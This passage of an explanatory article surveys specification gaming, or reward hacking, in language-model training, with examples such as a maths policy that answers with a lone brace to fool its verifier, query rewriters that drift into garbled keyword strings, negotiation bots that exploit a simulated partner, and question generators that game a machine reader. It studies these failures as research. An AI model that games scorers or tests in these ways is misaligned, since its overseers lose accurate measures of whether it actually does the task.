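# Specification gaming in language systems: outputs that satisfy a downstream scorer instead of the intended goal

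## The parts: a model, a downstream system, a score and an intended goal

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective but misses the goal behind it. Language models are susceptible to it because developers often train them to raise a score that another system produces. That system may be a program that compares answers, a formula for text similarity, a second language model, or a person giving ratings. The score stands in for something harder to measure.

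An example from mathematics shows the four parts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems. A program compared each answer with the correct one, and a small language model, fine-tuned for checking, rechecked the answers the program rejected. Late in training, Qwen2.5-7B began to answer with a lone "{", and the checking model accepted it. On one problem, where the correct answer was 0.3, the checking model's written reasoning treated the brace as the set {0.3} and concluded that it was equal to 0.3.

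The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The *downstream system* receives the policy's output, and its response determines the score. Here, that system is the checker, or *verifier*, a program or model that decides whether an answer matches a known correct one. The *score* is the verifier's verdict turned into a number. The *intended goal* is a model that solves maths problems, and it exists only in the minds of the people running the experiment.

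The *scorer* is whatever turns an output into a score. A *proxy score* is the score that training raises as a stand-in for the goal, and a *reference score* is a more trusted one that researchers keep out of training and use as a check. For their reference score, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes the same gap using three specifications. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy the designer writes down, and the revealed specification is what the system does. For the maths model, these are solving the problem, producing an answer that the verifier accepts, and printing a brace.

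### What the term covers

The usual definition, from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues' *Specification gaming* (2020), is "a behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended ...". One of their examples is a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in the task description, not in the learning algorithm, which worked as it should. They expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm may exploit a slightly wrong specification in intricate ways that a weaker one would miss.

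Specification gaming is also commonly called "reward hacking". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. So does *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), though it also notes a narrower usage. The narrow sense covers only what happens during reinforcement learning (training by trial, score and adjustment), while the broad sense covers any exploitation of a scoring rule, including by a finished model. Some evidence supports the broad sense, because the behaviour continues after training. In four pairs of open-weight models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the version with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed their test tasks 32% to 170% more often than the version it came from.

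### When a proxy can be gamed

Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average proxy score that a policy $\pi$ earns, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average true value of what it does. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the proxy hackable if the available policies include some pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

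Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy score and lowers the true value.

Their worked example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 2. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order to their true values. A coarse proxy that gives 1 for any room can also be hackable. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, it ranks the attic plus the bedroom (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone (true value 3). If the kitchen is worth 2, the proxy is no longer hackable.

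Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of behaviours, like this one, there is a proxy that cannot be gamed and yet is neither constant nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. Such a proxy never reverses the true order of two behaviours, but it may tie two that differ in true value, or rank one above the other when their true values are equal. If the set includes every policy that chooses its actions with some probability, every proxy can be gamed unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true value does, or one of the two measures gives every policy the same value.

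The simplest version of the proof mixes policies. Suppose a proxy cannot be gamed and neither the proxy nor the true value is constant. Then some policy is best on both measures and some policy is worst on both. If a mixture follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise, both measures rise steadily with $\lambda$. For any other policy, one mixture equals it on the proxy and one equals it on true value. If these two mixtures differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption that the proxy cannot be gamed. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two measures rank all policies alike.

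A language model chooses its words with some probability, so the result that any proxy short of a perfect ranking is hackable applies to it in principle. But the result only shows that bad policies exist, and training may never reach them. Skalse and colleagues say the definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, such as a dishwashing robot that neglects the dishes and solves climate change. No one expects training on dishes to produce that policy. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

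Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a test which nearly every proxy fails is of little use, and they ask for a threshold on the true reward. Their version starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the model before training. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), adapted slightly, the proxy is hackable if

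$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy with the highest proxy score. Pushing the proxy to its maximum leaves things worse than before training began. The brace fits if training runs to its end, since a model that answers every problem with "{" solves none of them. A milder case slips through: a policy that has truly improved on most problems and games the rest can still beat its starting point on average. Both definitions describe a proxy as a whole, and neither settles whether a particular output is a case of gaming.

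### Two places for the downstream system

In the maths case the downstream system is the scorer. It can also stand between the policy and the score. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, trained a policy to rewrite clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The policy writes a question $q$. A machine reader, meaning a question-answering model that picks its answer out of a given text, searches a set of web snippets and returns an answer $f(q)$. A formula $R$ then measures the word overlap between that answer and the known correct one, so the policy's score is

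$$R(f(q)).$$

The reader's parameters stay fixed throughout, and the policy has no access to its inner workings.

The formula does not include $q$, so a rewritten question can be ungrammatical and still get full marks if the reader returns the right answer. Whether that is gaming depends on what the designer wanted. Buck and colleagues wanted the best possible answer, so a garbled question that retrieves it is a success. If a designer wanted readable questions, the same output would clearly be gaming.

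The loophole is therefore in a different place in each arrangement. When the downstream system is the scorer, the policy is rewarded for a correct answer it didn't give. When the system sits between the policy and the scorer, the score can be entirely accurate about the answer but doesn't measure the text the policy wrote. *AI Finds A Way* draws a similar distinction between flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints. Fixing a flawed reward signal means changing what earns reward, while too few constraints usually call for a fix to the environment, which is what Buck and colleagues call their reader. *AI Finds A Way* acknowledges that the distinction is blurry because the reward and the environment together make up the task.

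### How a score changes the policy

Policy-gradient training turns scores into changes in the model. The policy writes some outputs, the scorer gives each one a number, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the better-scored outputs become more likely. In slightly simplified notation, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the update as

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

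Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an output from the policy, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives that output. The gradient term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how good $y$ was. The update makes $y$ more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

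Raw scores would make these updates very noisy, so most methods first subtract a baseline, usually an average. Buck and colleagues subtracted the average score of the rewrites their policy produced for the same question. An output then becomes more likely if it scores higher than the policy usually does on that prompt.

The formula doesn't include the intended goal, so a mistaken verdict enters $A$ exactly as a correct one does. The same update trains a model to solve equations and to print a brace.

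Many recent experiments use a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Proximal policy optimization, an older standard method, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected score. GRPO drops that model and instead compares a group of answers that the policy writes to the same prompt, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 8 in the runs of Huang and colleagues. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts all eight answers, none gets a positive advantage. If it accepts an answer that is only a brace and rejects the other seven, that answer gets a positive advantage, and a larger one than it would in a group with many accepted answers.

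Nothing so far holds the policy near ordinary text. That is the job of the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In its older form it subtracts from an output's reward the quantity

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the strength. The more an output's probability has grown since then, the more it costs. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty as the standard guard against over-optimising a reward model (a model trained on human preferences to predict how well people would rate an output). GRPO itself charges the penalty in the training loss instead of the reward.

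A rough calculation illustrates the penalty's strength. Suppose the starting model would print a lone brace once in a million answers, and training has made the brace nearly certain. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so with $\beta$ at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the older form would deduct about 0.55 from a reward of 1. That would leave the brace with about 0.45, still more than the zero reward for an ordinary wrong answer. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so a larger $\beta$ would also hold back real improvement.

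*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted towards reasoning problems with checkable answers, and that many adaptations of the older code turn them off. Huang and colleagues, for example, set their KL penalty to zero.

### Gaming and plain error

*Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) limits the term to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". For a trained policy, this means that training made the output more likely because the scorer credited it. A policy that gets a sum wrong has therefore not gamed anything, even if a faulty verifier happens to accept the answer. The model doesn't need to intend to game the scorer, since the update rule reinforces whatever outputs are credited.

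In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measure the condition during training. Every 10 training steps, their policy answers 100 evaluation problems twice. They count an output if it matches a known pattern (such as a lone symbol, gibberish or a bare claim to be correct), a rule-based checker hidden from the policy marks it wrong, and the verifier accepts it. They consider exploitation to have begun when the share of such outputs is at least five percentage points above its step 0 level in two consecutive evaluations. Measuring the increase from step 0 excludes mistakes the verifier was already making before the policy had learned from it.

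One control run shows why a flawed scorer is not enough to call something gaming. It paired a verifier that other policies had learned to exploit with a policy that rarely wrote outputs that could exploit it. Only five such outputs appeared in 76,800 samples, and the policy did not learn to exploit the verifier.

A finished model has no step 0 to compare against, so researchers need another comparison. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it, but this definition alone doesn't establish why the model took the action. Some of their tests include a comparison that helps. In one, the model plays a customer-service agent who must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The test measures how much more often the model omits the link for angry customers than for happy ones. Forgetfulness should affect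 both groups equally, so it cancels out. Another test has no such control. The model must summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty, and the prompt explains that the scoring code only checks loosely for an answer in the right format. Any invented summary that passes counts as gaming. A model that fills gaps out of habit would get the same result as one that responds to the lax check, so a high rate on this test is weaker evidence of gaming than a high rate on the first.

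## Rewriting questions for a machine reader

Google researchers built the *Jeopardy!* rewriter introduced above, called Active Question Answering, and rewarded it only for its effect on another system. As a result, nearly every question it wrote by the end of training began with the words "What is name". The answers still improved, which makes this a borderline case of gaming.

### How the rewriter learned

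The clues come from SearchQA, a collection of more than 140,000 *Jeopardy!* clues with their correct answers and snippets from Google search results. SearchQA's preprocessing lowercases the clues and removes very common words. The machine reader is a neural network called BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow). Buck and colleagues first trained BiDAF on the original clues, with the top ten snippets for each, and froze it.

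The policy began as a paraphrasing model. Because pairs of English sentences with the same meaning are scarce, the team trained a translation model on United Nations documents in six languages, then had it translate from English into English, a pairing it had not been trained on. The results were poor. For example, the model turned "What month, day and year did Super Bowl 50 take place?" into "What month and year goes back to the morning and year?" After further training on about 1.5 million pairs of similar questions, it produced "What year did superbowl take place?", which reads well enough but omits the month, the day and the number 50.

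Reinforcement learning then adjusted this paraphraser for 100,000 steps. The word-overlap formula that supplied the reward was the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is the share of the returned words that belong to the correct answer, and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that BiDAF returned. The score penalises long answers heavily. For example, the correct answer to one clue is Alaska, the state where the Cleveland Peninsula lies. Given the original clue, BiDAF returned a passage of more than 100 words that began with "alaska", for an F1 of 0.02. Given the rewrite "What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state state?", it returned only "alaska", for an F1 of 1.

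The full objective that training maximised is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q_0)}\big[R(f(q)) - B(q_0)\big] + \lambda\, H[\pi_\theta(q \mid q_0)].$$

Here $q_0$ is the original clue, $R$ is now the F1 score of BiDAF's answer $f(q)$, and $B(q_0)$ is the baseline described earlier. The last term is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are:

$$H = -\sum_{t}\sum_{w \in V} p_\theta(w \mid w_{<t}, q_0)\,\log p_\theta(w \mid w_{<t}, q_0).$$

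The outer sum runs over positions in the question, and the inner sum runs over a vocabulary $V$ of about 16,000 words and word fragments. A position contributes 0 if the policy assigns all its probability to one item, and about 9.7 if it assigns equal probability to all 16,000. Buck and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, so even a completely random question of twelve items would get a bonus of only about 0.12, while the maximum F1 is 1.

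The entropy term was added because training often collapsed. The policy could learn to send the same meaningless question for every clue and still collect a fair amount of reward, because BiDAF has a strong built-in bias about which parts of a text look like answers and will pick a plausible one even if the question contains no useful information. Once the policy puts nearly all its probability on one question, it stops trying others, so training has nothing better to reinforce. The entropy bonus preserves some variety, and Buck and colleagues report that it usually solves the problem. If $\lambda$ is too large, though, the policy may write at random.

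They also describe a more competitive failure, in which the policy barely changes the clue. This is safe because BiDAF learned from the original clues, but it does no better than sending the clue itself.

### The language it learned

*Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018) compares the clues with the rewrites produced before and after reinforcement learning, on a development set of about 12,000 questions. Its main example is the clue *Gandhi was deeply influenced by this count who wrote "War and Peace"*.

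| | Stripped clue | Paraphraser, before reinforcement learning | Policy, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi example | gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace | Who influenced count wrote war? | What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace? |
| Average length in words | 9.6 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| Average uses of each word in a question | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| Fluency according to a language model | middle | highest | lowest |

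The paraphraser restores a question word and produces something close to English, but it drops Gandhi and turns the question into one about who influenced the count. The trained policy's version is barely English, yet it keeps more of what a search would need. It includes "Gandhi" and "peace" twice each, shortens "influenced" to "influence", and drops "deeply", though it also loses "count" and "war".

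The trained policy's rewrites begin with "What is name" 99.8% of the time, while only nine of the paraphraser's rewrites and none of the original clues do. Buck and colleagues call this puzzling and guess that it reflects the answers, nearly all of which are names of some kind. The next most common openings, "What country is", "What is is" and "What state", occur 165 times in total, but the remaining 0.2% of 12,000 questions is only about 24, so either one of the published figures is wrong or they refer to different sets. The team removed the "What is name" opening before comparing fluency, because its very common words would have made the rewrites look more fluent than they are.

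The trained policy also makes less visible changes. It tends to use words that occur in fewer of the source texts, and singular forms instead of plurals. Its questions are twice as likely as the original clues to contain several words with the same stem. It sometimes invents words, such as "densey" for "dense".

Buck and colleagues suspect that the rewritten questions work because BiDAF understands little language and mostly ranks snippets by how well they match the question, as a search engine would. If so, a question that repeats rare words works better than a grammatical one because each repetition gives BiDAF's attention mechanism another chance to match the word to the text. Simpler word forms are also more likely to match some variant in the text. Even "densey" can work, since BiDAF reads words partly letter by letter and "densey" shares most of its letters with "dense". Through trial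 and error, the policy arrived at rough equivalents of two methods that search engines have long used, which are weighting rare words more heavily (tf-idf) and cutting words down to their stems.

This is a hypothesis, supported mainly by the fit between the language and BiDAF's design. A separate measurement supports part of it. Buck and colleagues had several versions of the rewriter paraphrase image captions and scored the results with BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with human-written references. The paraphraser scored 11.4 and the trained policy 8.6, although the trained policy was clearly better at getting answers from BiDAF. Better paraphrasing helped only up to a certain level. A paraphraser trained without the English question pairs scored 5.0 on BLEU, and its single rewrites also led to worse answers, by at least five points.

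### How much of the gain came from training

The main result combines the effects of a policy trained to write better questions and a second network that chooses among the answers to twenty different rewrites. The second network takes the clue, the rewrite and BiDAF's answer as input, and predicts whether the answer is better than average for that clue. The results on the 27,248 test clues make it possible to separate the effects of the policy and the second network.

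| What BiDAF receives | Test F1 | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original clue | 34.6 | 28.6 |
| One rewrite from the paraphraser | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| One rewrite from the trained policy | 36.8 | 30.6 |
| Twenty paraphraser rewrites, with a selector | 42.9 | 35.7 |
| Twenty trained-policy rewrites, with a selector | 45.6 | 38.7 |

With a single rewrite, paraphrasing alone lowers F1 by 3.6 points compared with sending the original clue. Reinforcement learning adds 5.8 points, for a net gain of only 2.2.

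Most of the improvement comes from asking many times. Asking twenty paraphrases of a clue and using a selector to choose among the answers beats asking the original clue by 8.3 points, without any reinforcement learning of the rewriter. Training the rewriter adds another 2.7 points, about a quarter of the total gain. Even a crude method that sends BiDAF subsets of the clue's words reaches 42.8 with its own selector. With a selector that always picked the best answer from the pool, every source of rewrites would reach an F1 of about 58. Training therefore probably did little to widen the range of clues that BiDAF could answer, and more likely made correct answers more frequent in the pool or easier for the selector to recognise.

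The text of both papers gives the total gain as 11.4 points, but the table implies 11.0. The first paper also reports a 32% relative gain, which matches 11.0, so 11.4 is probably a mistake.

### Whether the rewrites count as gaming

There is a good case that nothing here was gamed. The reward compared BiDAF's answers with known correct ones, and those answers improved on clues that neither model had trained on. The test in *Correlated Proxies* is whether optimisation leaves things worse than at the start. If correct answers are the goal, the policy passes comfortably, since its single rewrites score 36.8, compared with 31.0 for the paraphraser's. Only a machine needs to read the rewrites. People also adapt their language to machines when they type strings of keywords into search engines, and hardly anyone would call that cheating. In *Open Sourcing Active Question Reformulation with Reinforcement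 Learning*, Google's announcement of the public code, Huebscher and Nogueira (2018) count the learned strategy among the project's compelling findings.

The opposing view is that fluency was part of the specification, but the reward left it out and the policy lost it during training. Buck and colleagues chose not to train the reader alongside the policy because they wanted the policy "to communicate using natural language" with a system outside its control. The announcement illustrates the method with the question "When was Tesla born?", which becomes "When is Tesla's birthday" and "Which year was Tesla born". Readers of those examples would expect a system that writes ordinary questions.

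The published examples also include rewrites that got full scores for doubtful reasons. For one clue, "utah jazz retired 12 jersey" in its stripped form, BiDAF wrongly answered Karl Malone. When given one of the twenty rewrites, "What is name is name where utah jazz is retired jersey jersey?", it correctly answered John Stockton. That rewrite drops the number 12, the only detail in the clue that identifies the player, so the new wording led BiDAF to the right name by chance. In another case, the chosen rewrite ends in "hump around the world winter au to finish au de mon moist", and BiDAF's answer, Julia Roberts, still scores 1.

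On balance, the first reading better describes the policy as a whole. The team measured and reported correct answers, and the number of them increased. The loss of natural language is a real drawback that the score didn't measure, but it is more accurate to call it drift than gaming. The second reading fits particular outputs, such as the jersey question, where the credit is due more to the reader's learned tendencies than to anything in the question. It also fits the collapsed policy that the entropy term was meant to prevent, since a question that is the same for every clue can earn credit only by exploiting BiDAF's tendencies.

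Testing the rewrites on a second reader would help to show whether they improve the questions or only exploit BiDAF, since a real improvement should help other competent readers too. Buck and colleagues used one reader, but later researchers have tried the equivalent with search systems.

### Chatbots that bargain with a simulated partner

Buck and colleagues compare their result with one from *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), for which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained chatbots at Facebook to negotiate. Two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The chatbot first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for points won in conversations with another chatbot.

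The team kept this second chatbot fixed because, when both were learning, their messages moved away from human language. The score did not require English, so two models adapting to each other can settle on any signals that work between them. The team also kept training the model to imitate people in one update out of five. These measures mostly worked. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts real human messages, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that even this small rise may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English.

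Even when the chatbots' language stayed readable, reinforcement learning lowered their scores against people, whom the fixed partner was meant to simulate. The average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 against the simulated partner but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, because the share of negotiations with people that ended in agreement dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. The deals that people did accept were slightly better than before, at 6.4 points instead of 6.2. A version that also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message scored 8.3 against the simulated partner but only 4.6 against people, and reached agreement with them 57.2% of the time.

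The messages help explain the gap. The reward-seeking chatbots tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked much better on the simulated partner than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. The chatbot with lookahead also opened messages with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human data, messages that began with agreement usually came at the end of a conversation, so the simulated partner rarely objected, but people found the tactic frustrating.

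The negotiators are a clearer case of gaming than the *Jeopardy!* rewriter, even though their language is far more natural. The rewriter trained with BiDAF, the same system it would serve, so adapting to BiDAF's quirks helped it in the real task. The negotiators adapted to the quirks of a substitute for people, and part of what they learned was useless or harmful with the people they were meant to negotiate with.

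### Search queries since 2025

Researchers now train much larger models to write queries for search systems, usually with a reward based on how highly the relevant documents rank. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026) uses "query drift", an existing phrase in the field, to mean added terms that move a query away from what the user wanted. This can happen without the query drifting away from natural language, and vice versa. The paraphraser's "Who influenced count wrote war?" is close to English but moves away from the clue's meaning. The trained policy's "gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace" stays nearer to the subject, though it is much less like English.

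Whether trained queries become unnatural depends largely on the search system. Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When should I search more*, trained the same 3-billion-parameter model separately with two search systems, BM25 and ANCE. BM25 is a long-established formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. ANCE is a neural system that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and retrieves the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. With BM25, the model learned to write a single query listing every relevant keyword, while with ANCE it wrote several queries that resembled ordinary questions or statements.

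They also tested queries written for one search system on the other, which the *Jeopardy!* study had not done. The queries did significantly worse, so the model had learned what suits a particular system more than what makes a good query in general. Rewrites by people did worse than the trained ones, and some less readable queries did better with BM25. This supports Buck and colleagues' explanation of their own policy's language, that a system that matches keywords rewards lists of keywords. But it doesn't make those queries a case of gaming. When Wen and colleagues passed the documents found through ANCE to a separate question-answering model, its accuracy rose from 16.4% with the original queries to 31.6% with the rewrites.

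Fluent rewriting can make search results worse. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) examines queries rewritten by a language model that was instructed to rewrite them but not trained on search results. On 648 questions about finance, 35% of the rewrites made the results worse and 19% made them better. Nearly all the rewrites replaced some words, whether they helped or hurt, so replacement by itself can't explain the difference. The effect seemed to depend on whether the new words were closer to the documents' vocabulary or further from it. Some of the worst rewrites replaced informal phrasing that had matched the documents with formal language. The *Jeopardy!* paraphraser, which wrote fluent questions but lost 3.6 points, probably had the same problem.

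Repetition appeared again in *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to search PubMed, a database of medical papers, with reward for the share of relevant papers among the first 3,000 results. That share reached 65%, against 25% for the best earlier system. The model normally wrote out its reasoning before each query. In a version without this step, long queries earned reward early in training, and the model kept expanding them until, by step 600, it was repeating "ovarian atrophy". This version found only 52% of the relevant papers, which suggests that the early reward for long queries kept the model from finding a better strategy, rather than that repetition exploited the search engine. The objective included a KL penalty, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent the repetition.

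Some of the successful queries are just as strange. To check the claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed", the model wrote a pseudo-logical query for a Ron Dennis who is a person and employed or a person and unemployed. Logically, this excludes nobody of that name, but BM25 counts words, and the query contains the name four times. BM25 ranked the right article first, whereas the original claim had brought up pages about unemployment.

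Jiang and colleagues found another behavior that is harder to classify. The model often guessed the answer to a question from memory and put it into the query. They give the share of such queries on one set of trivia questions as 41.5% in the main text and 56.9% in an appendix. The model was rewarded for finding a document that contained the answer, so searching for the answer itself was very effective. Much of the gain on the trivia set disappeared when they removed the guesses. If the guess is right, the user gets a useful document, but the score then partly measures what the model already knew, not how well it searches.

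Training can also teach a rewriter to leave the query unchanged. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, retrained earlier rewriters for a strong neural search system and found that they converged on copying the user's query word for word. Buck and colleagues had warned of this safe option. Most rewrites scored lower than the original, so copying was hard to beat. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, which seems too strong, because the copied query gets the score it should. "Failure to explore" is a better description. They subtract a fixed penalty whenever the output is identical to the input, and give the model a list of rewriting strategies to choose from. On a set of multi-step questions, the score for ranking relevant documents near the top rose from 0.663 with the original queries to 0.696 with their best version. A rewriter can still avoid the penalty by changing a single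 character.

The most direct evidence of gaming comes from a deployed system. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter rewriter that TikTok retrains every week for its video search. A rewrite earns reward if TikTok's relevance model gives high scores to videos that users clicked on and low scores to videos they ignored. After several months, the rewrites were getting longer and longer. On the reward-based measures, this would have looked like continued progress. The problem showed up in a second group of measures, which included the length of the rewrites and how often the model finished one before reaching the length limit.

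The team then changed the reward to

$$r(\tilde q) = r_{\text{base}}(\tilde q)\cdot \min\!\left(\frac{L_{\text{target}}}{L},\,1\right)^{\lambda_L}\cdot \beta_{\text{cut}}^{\,c},$$

where $\tilde q$ is the rewrite, $r_{\text{base}}$ is the old reward and $L$ is the rewrite's length. The middle factor falls below 1 once the rewrite exceeds the target length, with $\lambda_L$ setting how fast. The exponent $c$ is 1 if the rewrite ran into the length limit and 0 otherwise, so the last factor applies only to rewrites that were cut off. Wen and colleagues kept both penalties mild on purpose. A single long rewrite loses little, but a policy that has become wordy across the board loses reward on almost everything it writes.

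## Writing questions that a machine reader can answer

In question generation, the question itself is the intended output, whereas the *Jeopardy!* rewriter used questions only to get answers from the machine reader. The policy receives a passage with a marked answer and has to write a question that the answer fits. These questions can be used in quizzes and tutoring software, or as training data for question-answering systems. A garbled question is unsuitable for most of these uses, even if a machine reader answers it correctly.

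Researchers began to train question-writing models on rewards because imitation gives no credit for a good question worded differently from the reference. SQuAD, the usual dataset, has only one human-written question for each passage and answer. *Putting the Horse Before the Cart* (Kumar, Ramakrishnan and Li, 2018) gives the example of "who is the widow of ray croc?" and "ray croc was married to whom?", which mean almost the same thing but share few words. A machine reader looks like a fairer scorer because it can return the right answer to either version. If it finds the marked answer, the question was presumably clear and relevant to the passage.

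### Why pointing at the answer is enough

Write $c$ for the passage, $a$ for the marked answer, $q$ for the policy's question and $f(q, c)$ for the answer that the reader returns. The reward is the word-overlap score used for the *Jeopardy!* rewriter:

$$R(q) = F_1\big(f(q, c),\, a\big).$$

Unlike the *Jeopardy!* rewriter, the question-writing policy is given the answer, and nothing in the formula stops it from putting hints to that answer in the question. The reader, like BiDAF, picks a span even if the question is nonsense, so the policy only needs to produce words that make the marked span the most likely choice. A question word such as "who" narrows the choice to spans of the right type, and a rare word from next to the answer indicates where the answer is.

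*Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* (Hosking and Riedel, 2019) describes a question-writing policy that was trained on a machine reader's score and learned to game it. One passage traces Methodist beliefs to several founders, including "john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)", with the two Wesleys as the marked answer. The human-written question is "who were two of the founders of the united methodist church?", while the policy wrote "who in anglicans ?"

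### Better scores, worse questions

Hosking and Riedel took a model trained to imitate SQuAD's questions and fine-tuned it on several rewards, while continuing some of the imitation training. One reward was the F1 score of a neural reader called QANet. Another was low perplexity under a separate language model, as a measure of fluency. The table shows how each score changed on test passages and the question each policy wrote about the Wesleys. Lower perplexity is better.

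| Reward | Reader's F1 | Perplexity | Question about the Wesleys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | – | which two methodist can be traced to the church 's founders? |
| Reader | +3.9 | +226 | who in anglicans ? |
| Language model | −3.7 | −13.4 | "according to the writings of the church 's founders", over and over |
| Both | +2.0 | −16.3 | who are the writings of the church 's founders? |

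Each reward on its own produced a different kind of nonsense. With the reader's reward, the reader's score rose by only 3.9 points and fluency collapsed. The language model's fluency reward produced a loop of probable words. Combining the two seemed to solve the problem, since the reader's score still rose and perplexity improved more than with the fluency reward alone.

Three workers rated 300 questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance to the passage and answer. With both rewards, average fluency fell from 3.34 to 3.05 and relevance from 3.12 to 2.75, while human-written questions scored 4.67 and 4.72. Rated fluency fell even though the policy had been trained on a measure of fluency and had improved on it. This can happen when the words of a question follow one another naturally but don't make sense together, as in "Who are the writings of the church 's founders?", which uses "who"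 for writings instead of people.

Hosking and Riedel also tried a learned reward, training a classifier to tell human-written questions from generated ones and rewarding the policy for questions the classifier labeled human-written. In one version, the classifier kept learning alongside the policy. Combining this version with the other two rewards raised the share of questions labeled human-written by 10 points from its level before fine-tuning, compared with 2.9 points for the other two rewards alone. Human raters gave the resulting questions 2.89 for fluency and 2.82 for relevance, both still below the original model's ratings.

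### Filtering with a score and training on it

Across the rated questions, the reader's score had a correlation of 0.439 with human relevance ratings, and the language model's score had a correlation of 0.355 with human fluency ratings. The first correlation is modest, accounting for about 19% of the variation in the relevance ratings. The larger problem is that, as Hosking and Riedel report, the scores identify the worst questions fairly well but barely separate mediocre questions from good ones. A good question will probably get a high score, but a mediocre one may too. Training pushes the policy towards the top of the scale, where the score is least informative.

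They therefore suggest using the scores to filter or rerank questions instead of training on them. A simple calculation shows why this is safer. Suppose a policy $\pi$ writes questions and a filter discards those with a score $s$ below some threshold $\tau$. The probability of any surviving question becomes

$$\pi_{\text{filter}}(q) = \frac{\pi(q)}{\Pr(s \ge \tau)}.$$

If half of all questions pass the filter, each one that passes becomes only twice as likely as before. A question like "who in anglicans ?" that the policy writes once in 100,000 attempts would appear once in 50,000. Reranking is also limited, since choosing the best of 20 candidates can make a question at most 20 times as likely. Training has no such limit, because repeated updates can turn a rare trick into the policy's normal output.

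Filtering also uses the score to reject bad questions, which is what the score does best. But a filter can't teach the policy to write better questions than it already does. Hosking and Riedel proposed this approach as future work and didn't test it.

### One reward that failed and one that worked

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, compared three rewards on HotpotQA, a set of about 100,000 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia articles. A language model scored fluency, a classifier scored relevance, and the machine reader SpanBERT scored answerability. The question generator saw the passage but no marked answer.

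Without a marked answer to compare against, the answerability reward measures the reader's confidence:

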